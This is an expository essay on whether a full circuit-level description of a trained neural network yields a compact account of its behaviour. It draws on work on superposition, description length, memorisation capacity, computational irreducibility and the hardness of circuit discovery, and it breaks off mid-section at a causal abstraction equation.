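# Whether a complete circuit-level description of a neural network yields a compact account of its behaviour

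## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs suit some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers in this field can read every weight of the networks they study, but nobody can explain in a page how a large network produces its answers. Researchers do not know whether a full map of a network's internal parts would reveal a short set of governing rules or only a very large structure with no short summary.

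### Trained networks and their complete description

A network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −4 and no bias gives 2 for the inputs 3 and 1, since 6 − 4 = 2, and gives 0 for the inputs 1 and 3, since 2 − 12 is negative. The number a unit gives on an input is its activation. Activations change from input to input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

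Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into making such a thing: an architecture (the layout of layers and operations), a dataset, an objective that measures how badly the network does on the data, and a learning rule. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. It finds, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

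$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here θ is all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many times.

A complete description of a neural network specifies all its weights, connections and elementary operations, so that its output on any input can be computed by arithmetic alone. The architecture and final weights together are such a description. For a language model, the output is a list of probabilities for the next word or word-piece, and a separate program then picks one, often at random. A compact account is a description much shorter than the weights that still predicts the behaviour in question to a stated accuracy.

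The gap between describing a network completely and understanding it is odd by the standards of other sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare it to a biologist knowing the precise reactions in every cell of a body and still not understanding the body. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, not opacity, because an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. A log of every calculation the network performs on a given input is the obvious candidate for an explanation, and it even amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assess this log against their criteria for a good explanation. It meets the criteria of accuracy, causal detail and falsifiability, but it fails on simplicity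 because it compresses nothing, and it treats each input as a separate case.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A shorter description needs larger units than single multiplications. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for such units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, by studying its neurons one at a time. Some neurons responded to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and others responded to the same curves in other orientations. A curve at a given angle is an example of a feature, which is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron.

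Olah and colleagues could also see how the curve detectors work. Earlier, cruder curve detectors feed the later ones through 5-by-5 grids of weights. In the grid that links two detectors of the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires where the earlier one has detected pieces of curve in the right places. A circuit is a set of network parts, like these connected curve detectors, that together with the connections between them carry out an identifiable computation. As a check, Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve detector by hand according to their understanding, and the result behaved much like the original. They also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, a gap that matters a good deal for a complete account and less for an outline of the main mechanism.

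Other neurons respond to several things that have nothing relevant in common. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the compression of the features $f$ as $x = Wf$ and their recovery as $f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important and gave each its own dimension.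 When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

The pentagon's five directions, each of length 1 and spaced 72 degrees apart, interfere with one another. When one feature is on, the signal is 1 along its own direction, about 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and about −0.81 along the two far ones. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes everything except the true feature. When two features that are not neighbours are on, each partly cancels the other and both drop below the threshold. The only signal left belongs to the feature between them, which is absent. If features are rare, such collisions are rare too, and the network does better by tolerating them than by dropping three features altogether. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory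 of deep learning, accordingly treats superposition as a form of compression, in which common or important features tend to get cleaner directions and rare ones share.

A compact account is harder to find if the network has already compressed its features, because an account that lists them separately has to undo the compression and may be longer than the weights. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that real networks are in some sense noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. Their evidence comes from toy models, and they say it is very unclear how much of it carries over to real networks.

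A neuron may fire on pictures of cars without the network using it to recognise cars. Researchers test for use by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see how its output changes. If a network contains wheel detectors, an experimenter can set their activations to zero on a batch of car photographs and compare the network's score for "car" before and after. If the score falls for cars but barely changes for dogs, the wheel detectors help the network recognise cars. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, require slightly more before they call a pattern of activations a representation of a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to make the network mistake one input for another by transplanting the pattern.

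All this rests on working assumptions. Olah and colleagues set out three, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers. They report that the strong claim that networks represent all concepts as directions is false for some models, and that the field still has no satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had defined a feature, roughly, as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. The notion may still be useful, but "list all the features" is not yet a well-defined instruction.

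### Measuring how short an account is

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a description, including whatever it leaves to be corrected. It is a sum of two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{corrections, given the rule})$$

A one-word theory makes the first part very short, but the second part must then spell out every case the theory fails to predict, which adds to the total length.

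Addition modulo 113 makes a good worked example. It is clock arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours: add two numbers from 0 to 112 and, if the result is 113 or more, subtract 113. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and so takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, which makes about 87,000 bits for the table. The rule takes one line. As a piece of program code, `(a+b)%113`, it has nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits a character. (This presumes a reader who knows the programming language. Every description length presumes some background of this kind, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi write it into their definition.)

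If a network learns the table imperfectly, so that its outputs depart from the rule in 100 places, a description of what it does must list those places. Each exception requires a row, a column and the actual output, which at 6.82 bits each come to about 20.5 bits. The full description is then roughly 2,100 bits, still about a fortieth of the size of the table. An exception takes three times as many bits as a plain entry, so under this simple scheme the rule stops shortening the description once about a third of the outputs depart from it. For a table of random numbers, no rule is likely to help.

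Compactness comes in degrees. Someone who noticed only that the order of the two numbers makes no difference could leave out the duplicates and store 6,441 entries in about 44,000 bits. This regularity halves the description, but few people would call the result compact. Showing that a network has structure therefore doesn't establish how much that structure shortens the description.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, which is nearly the same sum with the signs reversed. They call an explanation hard to vary when no small edit improves that score. An extra clause that fits one awkward data point improves the score only if it raises the logarithm of accuracy by more than it raises complexity.

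A short rule that predicts a network's outputs may still misdescribe how the network computes them. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry. The one-line rule for modular addition predicts this network's answers, but it is not a faithful explanation of them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation a network performs, and not only its output.

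### Short, intelligible, and short in the wrong place

In ordinary computing, a compact account of how a program works is called an algorithm. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows are labelled with the names of operations on data. A program implements the algorithm if you can obtain the program by replacing each arrow with a piece of program. The full sequence of matrices in a neural network already meets this definition. But Seiller argues that such a list should not count as algorithmically informative, because people use algorithms to communicate how a computation works, and a list as long as the program does not do that. He therefore also requires the algorithm to be succinct. For a program of size $n$, the algorithm's size must be at most $f(n)$, where $f$ grows more slowly than $n$, so the algorithm becomes a vanishing fraction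 of the program as $n$ grows.

Most large programs have no such algorithm, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ strings that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten bits. Seiller concludes that one should not expect a succinct algorithm for a generic setting of a network's weights. Trained weights are not generic, because gradient descent selected them for doing well on data with plenty of regularity, and Seiller leaves open whether trained networks contain recoverable succinct algorithms. The definition also concerns what happens as programs grow without limit, and it sets no threshold for a network of a particular size.

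Many networks have a short description that nobody would accept as an explanation, namely the recipe for training them. A training script for the modular addition network needs the architecture, the one-line rule that generates the data, the objective, the learning rule and the random seed that fixes the starting weights. Run on the same machine in the same way, it should reproduce every weight, and it may well be thousands of times shorter than the weights. But it contains nothing about the Fourier transforms the network uses. A short account of how to produce a network is therefore no evidence that there is a short account of what the network does. This distinction matters to an argument by Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, discussed in the next section. For a large language model, the recipe is short only if it leaves out the training text.

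Whether a description is short is a separate question from whether a person can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression. Someone who understands the swing of a pendulum, for example, can replace a long table of positions with an equation and a starting point. But they add that a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand. A description can also be easy to understand line by line and still have no shorter version, as with a telephone directory. A complete catalogue of circuits could turn out the same way, with clear entries but no summary of the whole.

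The existence of intelligible accounts is also an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important about how a neural network behaves, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to the computation but which no explanation could make understandable to humans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field needs some version of the principle, but they don't argue that it is true.

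### An account of what?

How short an account can be depends on what it has to predict. Sometimes that is only the network's output on one input, as when we ask why it labelled a particular photograph a dog. Sharkey and colleagues say this kind of question drove an earlier strand of interpretability research. A few features may be enough to answer it, and the answer need not hold for the next photograph.

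A wider target is performance on one task, which can mean how the network solves a whole class of problems or just how often it succeeds. "Right on 99% of the table" is a very compact account of the success rate, but it leaves out which entries the network gets wrong. Simon and colleagues aim mostly at aggregate quantities like this and give up the detail, arguing that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world.

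The most demanding target is the network's behaviour on every input. For modular addition that means 12,769 cases. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has 125 trillion possible three-piece prompts. Short accounts of single tasks add up to a short account of the whole only if the tasks share most of their machinery. Otherwise, the thousands of short accounts are long when combined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise existing circuit research on this point, because most studies describe one circuit at a time and pay little attention to how circuits combine.

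Each of these targets also needs a stated precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and extend it to the choice of measure. A rough account is enough for an engineer who wants to nudge a model's behaviour, but someone who has to guarantee that a critical system will never do a certain thing needs a more precise account, which will probably be longer.

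## Arguments about how far a trained network can be compressed

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that a much shorter description probably could not replace the weights of a network with human-like abilities. They point out that a network that can learn to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than a hundred lines of code. Students on deep learning courses come to understand that code, but nobody has a comparable grasp of the millions of weights that training produces.

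### A complicated world and a complicated network

Lillicrap and Kording argue that the world is full of arbitrary detail that competent behaviour depends on. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. No general principle yields these facts and nobody is born knowing them. Anything that deals with balloons as well as a person does must have learned and stored them, along with similar facts about the roughly 30,000 kinds of object that people know. Lillicrap and Kording infer that most of the information in a working model comes from the world and does not compress. They also argue that understanding requires a compact description, at least so far, since someone may yet find a way to reason about systems that have none. They conclude that people can understand how a trained network came about, but not the trained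 network itself. They extend this conclusion to brains, a step that a later section examines.

Two games illustrate compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way even to judge how good a position is. Someone could list rules for playing Go well in order of importance, but the list would have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones would still hold a lot of information about how to play better. The section on laws of training considers how many rules such a tail implies. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, largely without success.

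Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of describing Go play compactly partly to the number of possible games. They estimate that there are 10^1600 reasonably probable games, from 800 moves with 100 options each, so a piece of knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves about 10^1599.7. This part of the argument is weak, because there are also about 10^1600 pairs of 800-digit numbers, and a short method can add any of them. Nobody has found a comparably short method for playing Go. Given how many people have looked, that is decent evidence that none exists, but they may have missed one. The evidence from networks has the same limitation. In 2019, engineers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of the compressed versions either.

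The temperature and pressure of a gas predict a good deal about it without a list of every molecule's state, so a neural network might also have a useful middle level of description. Lillicrap and Kording reject this analogy because atoms in a gas are interchangeable and retain little of their history, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of events since birth. They add that a model that performs a task must contain the detail the task requires, so it cannot be compact if that detail cannot be compressed. This second argument applies only to models that perform the task. A network could have a short account of its average accuracy even if its individual answers have none, just as temperature is useful without predicting where any one molecule will go. Lillicrap and Kording themselves grant that lossy descriptions can be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements.

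They limit their claim, allowing that someone may devise an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a strong Go network directly, without training it. Worden (2026), in the draft paper *AI and World Models*, goes further and holds that a tractable theory of a large network is impossible, because any theory of it would be an unstructured catalogue of billions of weights. He gives the example of a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The only possible theory of that program, he says, is the table. But someone who checked the table and found that every entry agreed with ordinary multiplication could replace it with one line, as with the table for addition modulo 113.

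### Facts and the rule for retrieving them

A telephone directory is long, but the instructions for using it are short. A network's knowledge might divide in the same way, into a table of facts and a brief procedure for looking them up. The complete account would then still be long, but a person could understand the procedure, which may be the part that puzzles people, without reading the table.

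Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a case that cleanly separates stored facts from the rule for retrieving them. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models from scratch on short biographies of them. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name. For ten million people, the total including names is about 516 million bits, and no rule can shorten that because the facts are random. The retrieval rule can be stated in one sentence: when asked for an attribute of a person, give the stored value.

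The networks did learn something like this rule. After further training on questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", they could answer with facts that had appeared only in biographies, so the facts were not tied to one wording. But this depended on the training text. When each person had only one fixed biography, networks could memorise the biographies word for word and still be nearly useless for answering questions about them, as the same two researchers had found in earlier work. Training may or may not produce a clean split between facts and rule.

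A network's behaviour may split cleanly into a table of facts and a rule without its weights splitting the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models from scratch without MLP layers, which process each word position separately and which many researchers regard as the place where a model keeps facts. Given enough training, these models stored just as much as models with MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li infer from the density of storage that knowledge is held very compactly across all the layers. Someone could therefore describe such a network as a table plus a rule, and be right about its answers, without being able to locate the table in the weights.

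Much of what a capable network learns also isn't a list of independent entries. The invented biographies were designed to be unrelated, so changing one person's employer affects nothing else. But in Go, the value of one stone depends on the stones around it, and telling a cat from a dog in poor light doesn't reduce to independent entries either. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore weakest for plain facts, which take up a lot of space but are easy to set aside, and strongest for skills with a great many interacting exceptions.

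### How much a network can store

If a complete account consists mostly of stored detail, its length depends largely on how much detail the network stores. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the information in the biographies they trained networks on with the number of parameters (weights and biases) in each network. Across sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best networks held about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and held about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

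In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. A network that has memorised a sequence gives it a high probability, which allows the sequence to be encoded in fewer bits. Random sequences have no general pattern to learn, so the number of bits saved measures memorisation. As the dataset grew, total memorisation rose and then levelled off. One network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equal to about 35,700 sequences. Across the networks, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored none of the data.

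These numbers vary with the experimental set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) presents the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which follows Morris and colleagues' method with random labels in a different set-up, reports about 0.8 bits and describes this as the storage its networks achieved, not a limit on the architecture.

A network with a billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter, and 250 megabytes at 2 bits. The same network takes up 2 gigabytes when saved at 16 bits per weight. As plain text, 450 megabytes is the length of several hundred novels, which is too long to be a compact account. This figure is extrapolated from a measurement on networks of at most about 20 million parameters, but it gives a sense of the scale.

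Capacity measures how much a network could store, not how long an account of its behaviour must be. A billion-parameter network trained only on addition modulo 113 has the same capacity as any other of its size, but if it learned the task perfectly, its behaviour can be described in 72 bits. Random sequences are also the worst case, because no description of them is shorter than the full list. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, memorisation of particular passages declined once the dataset outgrew the network's capacity, and prediction of unseen text began to improve. They mention as a possible reason that a network that can no longer hold each passage separately has to share information between passages.

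Large models must rely heavily on sharing. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of its training text, and no known method compresses text nearly that much. Competent behaviour therefore can't require storing most of what the training text contains, let alone all the detail of the world.

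A full account of a network's behaviour could be longer than the network's measured capacity. The measurements are lower bounds, because training may stop short of the most a network could hold. An account of behaviour on every input must also cover inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, where the output may depend on the random starting weights.

### The case for simplicity

Some theorists think networks are simpler than their size suggests because simple functions are easier for them to reach. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found a strong form of this bias in networks with random weights, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether it explains why networks do well on new data. They used functions that take seven binary digits and return one. Such a function is just a list of 128 answers, and there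 are 2^128 possible lists, or about 3 × 10^38. To measure a function's complexity $K$, they ran its list through a compression method related to the one in zip files. They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function came out. The probability of a function $f$ falls off roughly as

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each extra unit of complexity thus lowers the limit on the probability by a fixed factor. The bias matters because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a learner without the bias would nearly always land on a complicated one.

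Earlier studies had no good way to weaken the bias toward simple functions and see whether performance suffered. Mingard and colleagues found that they could weaken it in networks whose nonlinear function is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, by widening the spread of the initial random weights. They trained networks on 64 of a target function's 128 answers and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors on the test half than the weakly biased ones, and a learner that picked at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance. All of them did badly on very complex targets.

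This supports one half of a reply to Lillicrap and Kording, that networks do not add unnecessary complexity. However, a network can't remove complexity that the data impose. The simplest function that fits ten million random biographies is still enormous. The experiment also covers only the network's outputs and does not show how the network computes them.

Compression also enters theories of why trained networks work on new data. A textbook bound, in the form Mingard and colleagues use, concerns a network that makes no errors on $m$ training examples and that someone can describe in $K$ bits, in a code fixed beforehand. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most about

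$$\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Few descriptions are short, so a short one is unlikely to fit a lot of data by chance and then fail on new data. For a description of a million bits and ten million examples, the bound on the error rate is about 7% at 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$). For 3.6 billion bits, the bound falls below 100% only with more than 2.5 billion examples. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes how to find the description length $K$ in practice, by rounding the weights to a few values, encoding the result as a binary string and counting its bits.

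Under these bounds, a short description implies good performance, but a network that performs well may not have a short description. Rounding and compressing the weights also doesn't make the network easier to understand.

Encoding a network's training gives a shorter code than encoding its weights directly. In *Requential Coding* (2026), a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates. The sender transmits only the information by which the teacher's text departs from the student's predictions, and the receiver replays the student's training to obtain the same weights. By this measure, larger networks compress to smaller sizes than smaller networks with the same error. Part of this gain comes from the extra computation needed to replay a larger network's training. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives a related theorem about a network that must predict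 each example before training on it. The excess error the network accumulates is an upper bound on the description length of its final parameters, provided that the receiver already has the training inputs and the learning algorithm.

So a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it has learned. But these codes give a procedure for producing the weights, as the training script for the modular addition network does, without explaining what the weights do.

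### Short rules that take too long to run

How short a description can be also depends on how much computing its user can afford. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this into the definition. They take the two-part sum from the previous section, a rule plus its corrections, and admit only programs that finish within a time limit $T$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

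Here $X$ is the data, $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that run within the limit, and $|P|$ is a program's length in bits. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the selected program epiplexity. It measures how much structure an observer under the same limit can extract from the data. The other term measures how much remains random to that observer.

One example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both easy to state, yet the trained network holds megabytes of information. With unlimited computing power, a very short program could play perfect Go without this information by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. That search would take far too long in practice, so a player with limited time needs learned knowledge of positions.

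Lillicrap and Kording's Go example does not fit the premise that complexity comes from the world. Go has almost no arbitrary detail, since its rules fit on a page. A Go network is large because computing is scarce, and a shorter program could play as well if it had enough computing. The facts about balloons do fit the premise, because they take a long description only as a result of the world being arbitrary, and more computing would not shorten it.

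Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A fixed table of eight entries determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. The results differed across three tables, although all three are the same size. Under the table known as rule 15, the models learned the answer quickly and needed little structure. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and kept accumulating structure, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to moving patterns whose collisions a model can learn to predict.

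In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let a model write out the intermediate rows. With little computing, it did worse than a model that jumped straight to the last row. Past a certain budget it suddenly did better, and the measured amount of structure dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned the eight-entry table and was applying it row by row. A large amount of learned structure can therefore conceal a tiny rule, but Finzi and colleagues regard this case as unusual. For natural data, they expect more computing to uncover more structure. Under standard assumptions about how error falls with training, they derive that the amount of structure keeps growing with the dataset, though more slowly than the dataset itself. Structure made up only a tiny part of the total information in the text, chess games and images they measured. In the images, over 99% of the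 information was noise, such as the exact values of pixels.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might look for a proof that nobody can understand a network trained on a complex task. Such a proof could not show that a particular network has no short description of any kind, because of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that Finzi and colleagues cite. For any given system of mathematical axioms, no proof can show that a specific string needs a description longer than a certain constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits. Nearly all long strings do need a longer description, but nobody can prove it of any given string. A usable impossibility proof would have to consider only descriptions with a limited running time or a particular form.

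### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram (2024) reaches a conclusion close to Lillicrap and Kording's, but he argues from computational irreducibility rather than from the detail of the world. This is the claim that some processes with short rules have no shortcut to their outcome, so finding out what happens at step 1,000 requires running about 1,000 steps. Rule 30 is the usual example. Wolfram believes that such processes are everywhere among simple programs, and that training picks out pieces of them that happen to give the right answers. If so, anyone can trace what a trained network does step by step, but in general there will be no overall explanation of how it works.

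His evidence comes from systems much simpler than ordinary networks. He first trained a conventional network of about 100 parameters to reproduce a simple function with a few jumps, then showed that a mesch in which each neuron has only two inputs could learn it too. He next removed continuous numbers by using what he calls a rule array, a grid of cells in which each position uses one of two cellular automaton tables. The choice of table at each position serves as the weights. Each training step changes one choice at random and keeps the change if the result is no worse.

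One task was to find an array in which the pattern that grows from a single black cell dies out after exactly 50 steps. The procedure found a different solution for each sequence of random changes, and most of the solutions look like a jumble. Wolfram also built a simple solution by hand, with a single instance of the second table in the right place, and reports that random mutation normally doesn't find it. With arrays of the logical operations AND and XOR, 50,000 mutations produced good approximations to the function with jumps, but again he could not identify a mechanism.

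These experiments show that learning by trial and error can succeed without producing anything orderly, even where an orderly solution exists. Wolfram's comparison of AND and XOR arrays is a greater problem for the hope of a compact account. The arrays he designed to be clear were considerably larger than the smallest ones that compute the same function, and the smallest ones looked random, so for these functions the shortest description is not the readable one.

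The experiments do not prove that the trained arrays are irreducible. Wolfram infers it from how complicated they look, and writes of processes that "we can expect to be computationally irreducible". Appearance is a poor test, because the weights of the modular addition network would look like a jumble to anyone who did not think of Fourier transforms. One of Wolfram's own results also suggests that the disorder comes partly from the training method. When he started from a uniform array and always made the single most helpful change, the search for a pattern with a set lifetime found a solution he calls very "mechanical". Real networks learn by gradient descent, which is closer to that procedure than to random mutation (though always taking the best step got stuck when he tried it on the function with jumps). His choice of tasks may also matter. Dying out after exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary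 goal with little regularity that an orderly mechanism could use, whereas language and images have a great deal.

Irreducibility is a different obstacle from the one Lillicrap and Kording describe. Rule 30 can be completely described in eight bits, but there is no fast way to compute its result. An irreducible process can therefore have a compact account that is slow to use. An ordinary network computes each output in a fixed number of layers, so it runs quickly, but listing its weights takes a long description. The failure of language models to make progress on rule 30 also suggests that networks are bad at learning irreducible targets, and Wolfram agrees that machine learning typically fails on them. The functions that networks do learn well are therefore likely to have considerable regularity, even if the networks' inner workings are messy.

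Despite his pessimism, Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where a short law holds, and he counts the smooth behaviour of a gas among them. He is therefore more sympathetic to the analogy with gases than Lillicrap and Kording are, and expects large networks to show similar regularities, as their smooth training curves already do. But he doubts whether these regularities will reveal anything about how the network processes information. He thinks they may be more like the brain waves on an EEG, which are real and easy to record but may show little about what the brain is computing.

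## Whether the right circuit description can be found, and whether there is only one

A trained network may have a compact account that nobody can find. It may also have several that fit equally well but give conflicting explanations of how the network works. Researchers have studied both possibilities through proofs about idealised networks and experiments on small ones.

### The cost of searching

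A network with $n$ neurons contains $2^n$ sets of neurons, and each set is a candidate circuit. Twelve neurons give 4,096 sets, which a computer can test one by one, but 100 neurons give about 10^30. A search through that many candidates can still be fast if it can rule out most of them without testing them. Navigation software does this to find the shortest of a vast number of routes between two cities almost at once. Circuit discovery would be easy if it had a similar shortcut.

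*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, and so almost certainly intractable. Multilayer perceptrons are plain stacks of layers of neurons, and they also form part of the larger networks behind language models. A problem is tractable if some procedure solves every instance in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. NP-hard problems have no such procedure unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, and most computer scientists believe it is true.

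Adolfi and colleagues' basic example is the sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that still gives the whole network's output after an experimenter removes all the others. For a single input, deciding whether a network contains a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, which means that the problem is NP-hard but anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder, because even checking one candidate may involve going through all the inputs. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers and when an approximate answer is enough. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and the paper also rules out efficient methods that give the right answer only with high probability.

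Other things researchers want to know vary widely in difficulty:

| What the researcher wants | For one input, or a given set | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Probably harder than NP |
| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
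| The number of sufficient circuits | Intractable | Intractable |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable | Tractable | Open |
| Neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another | Tractable | Open |

Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if one of its neurons is known to be indispensable. A program can find such a circuit by removing neurons one after another until the output changes. The circuit before the last removal is sufficient, and the last neuron removed is indispensable to it, but it may still contain any number of superfluous neurons. One well-known automated method works roughly this way, deleting each component whose absence makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why such methods find interesting circuits that are often larger than necessary, or unfaithful on new inputs.

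These worst-case results show that no efficient procedure succeeds on every network, including networks whose weights someone has arranged so that finding a small circuit amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle. Training selects weights for low error and has no obvious reason to produce such puzzles, so trained networks could be much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often give different answers about which circuit produces a behaviour. That evidence is indirect, because weak methods would give different answers on easy networks too. Their proofs also provide some reason for optimism, because the NP-complete queries convert efficiently into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, but existing programs solve many practical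 cases reasonably well.

Researchers also don't have to search through sets of neurons. Someone who suspects that a modular addition network uses Fourier transforms can test that idea without knowing the smallest circuit. The smallest circuit is also not necessarily a compact account. A circuit of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 weights each is small next to a large language model, but it still contains a million numbers. The hardness results rule out a general method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, but a given network may still have a compact account, and somebody may still find it.

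### How an algorithm can match a network

Since counting the sufficient circuits is intractable, a researcher who has found one usually can't tell how many others would do as well. To compare rival explanations, researchers also need a criterion for when an algorithm describes what a network does internally. Causal abstraction is the most developed criterion, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set it out in detail. An algorithm has variables, such as whether two symbols are the same, and a mapping links each variable to some part of the network. The algorithm explains the network if interventions on the network have the same effects, under the mapping, as the matching interventions on the algorithm:

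$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

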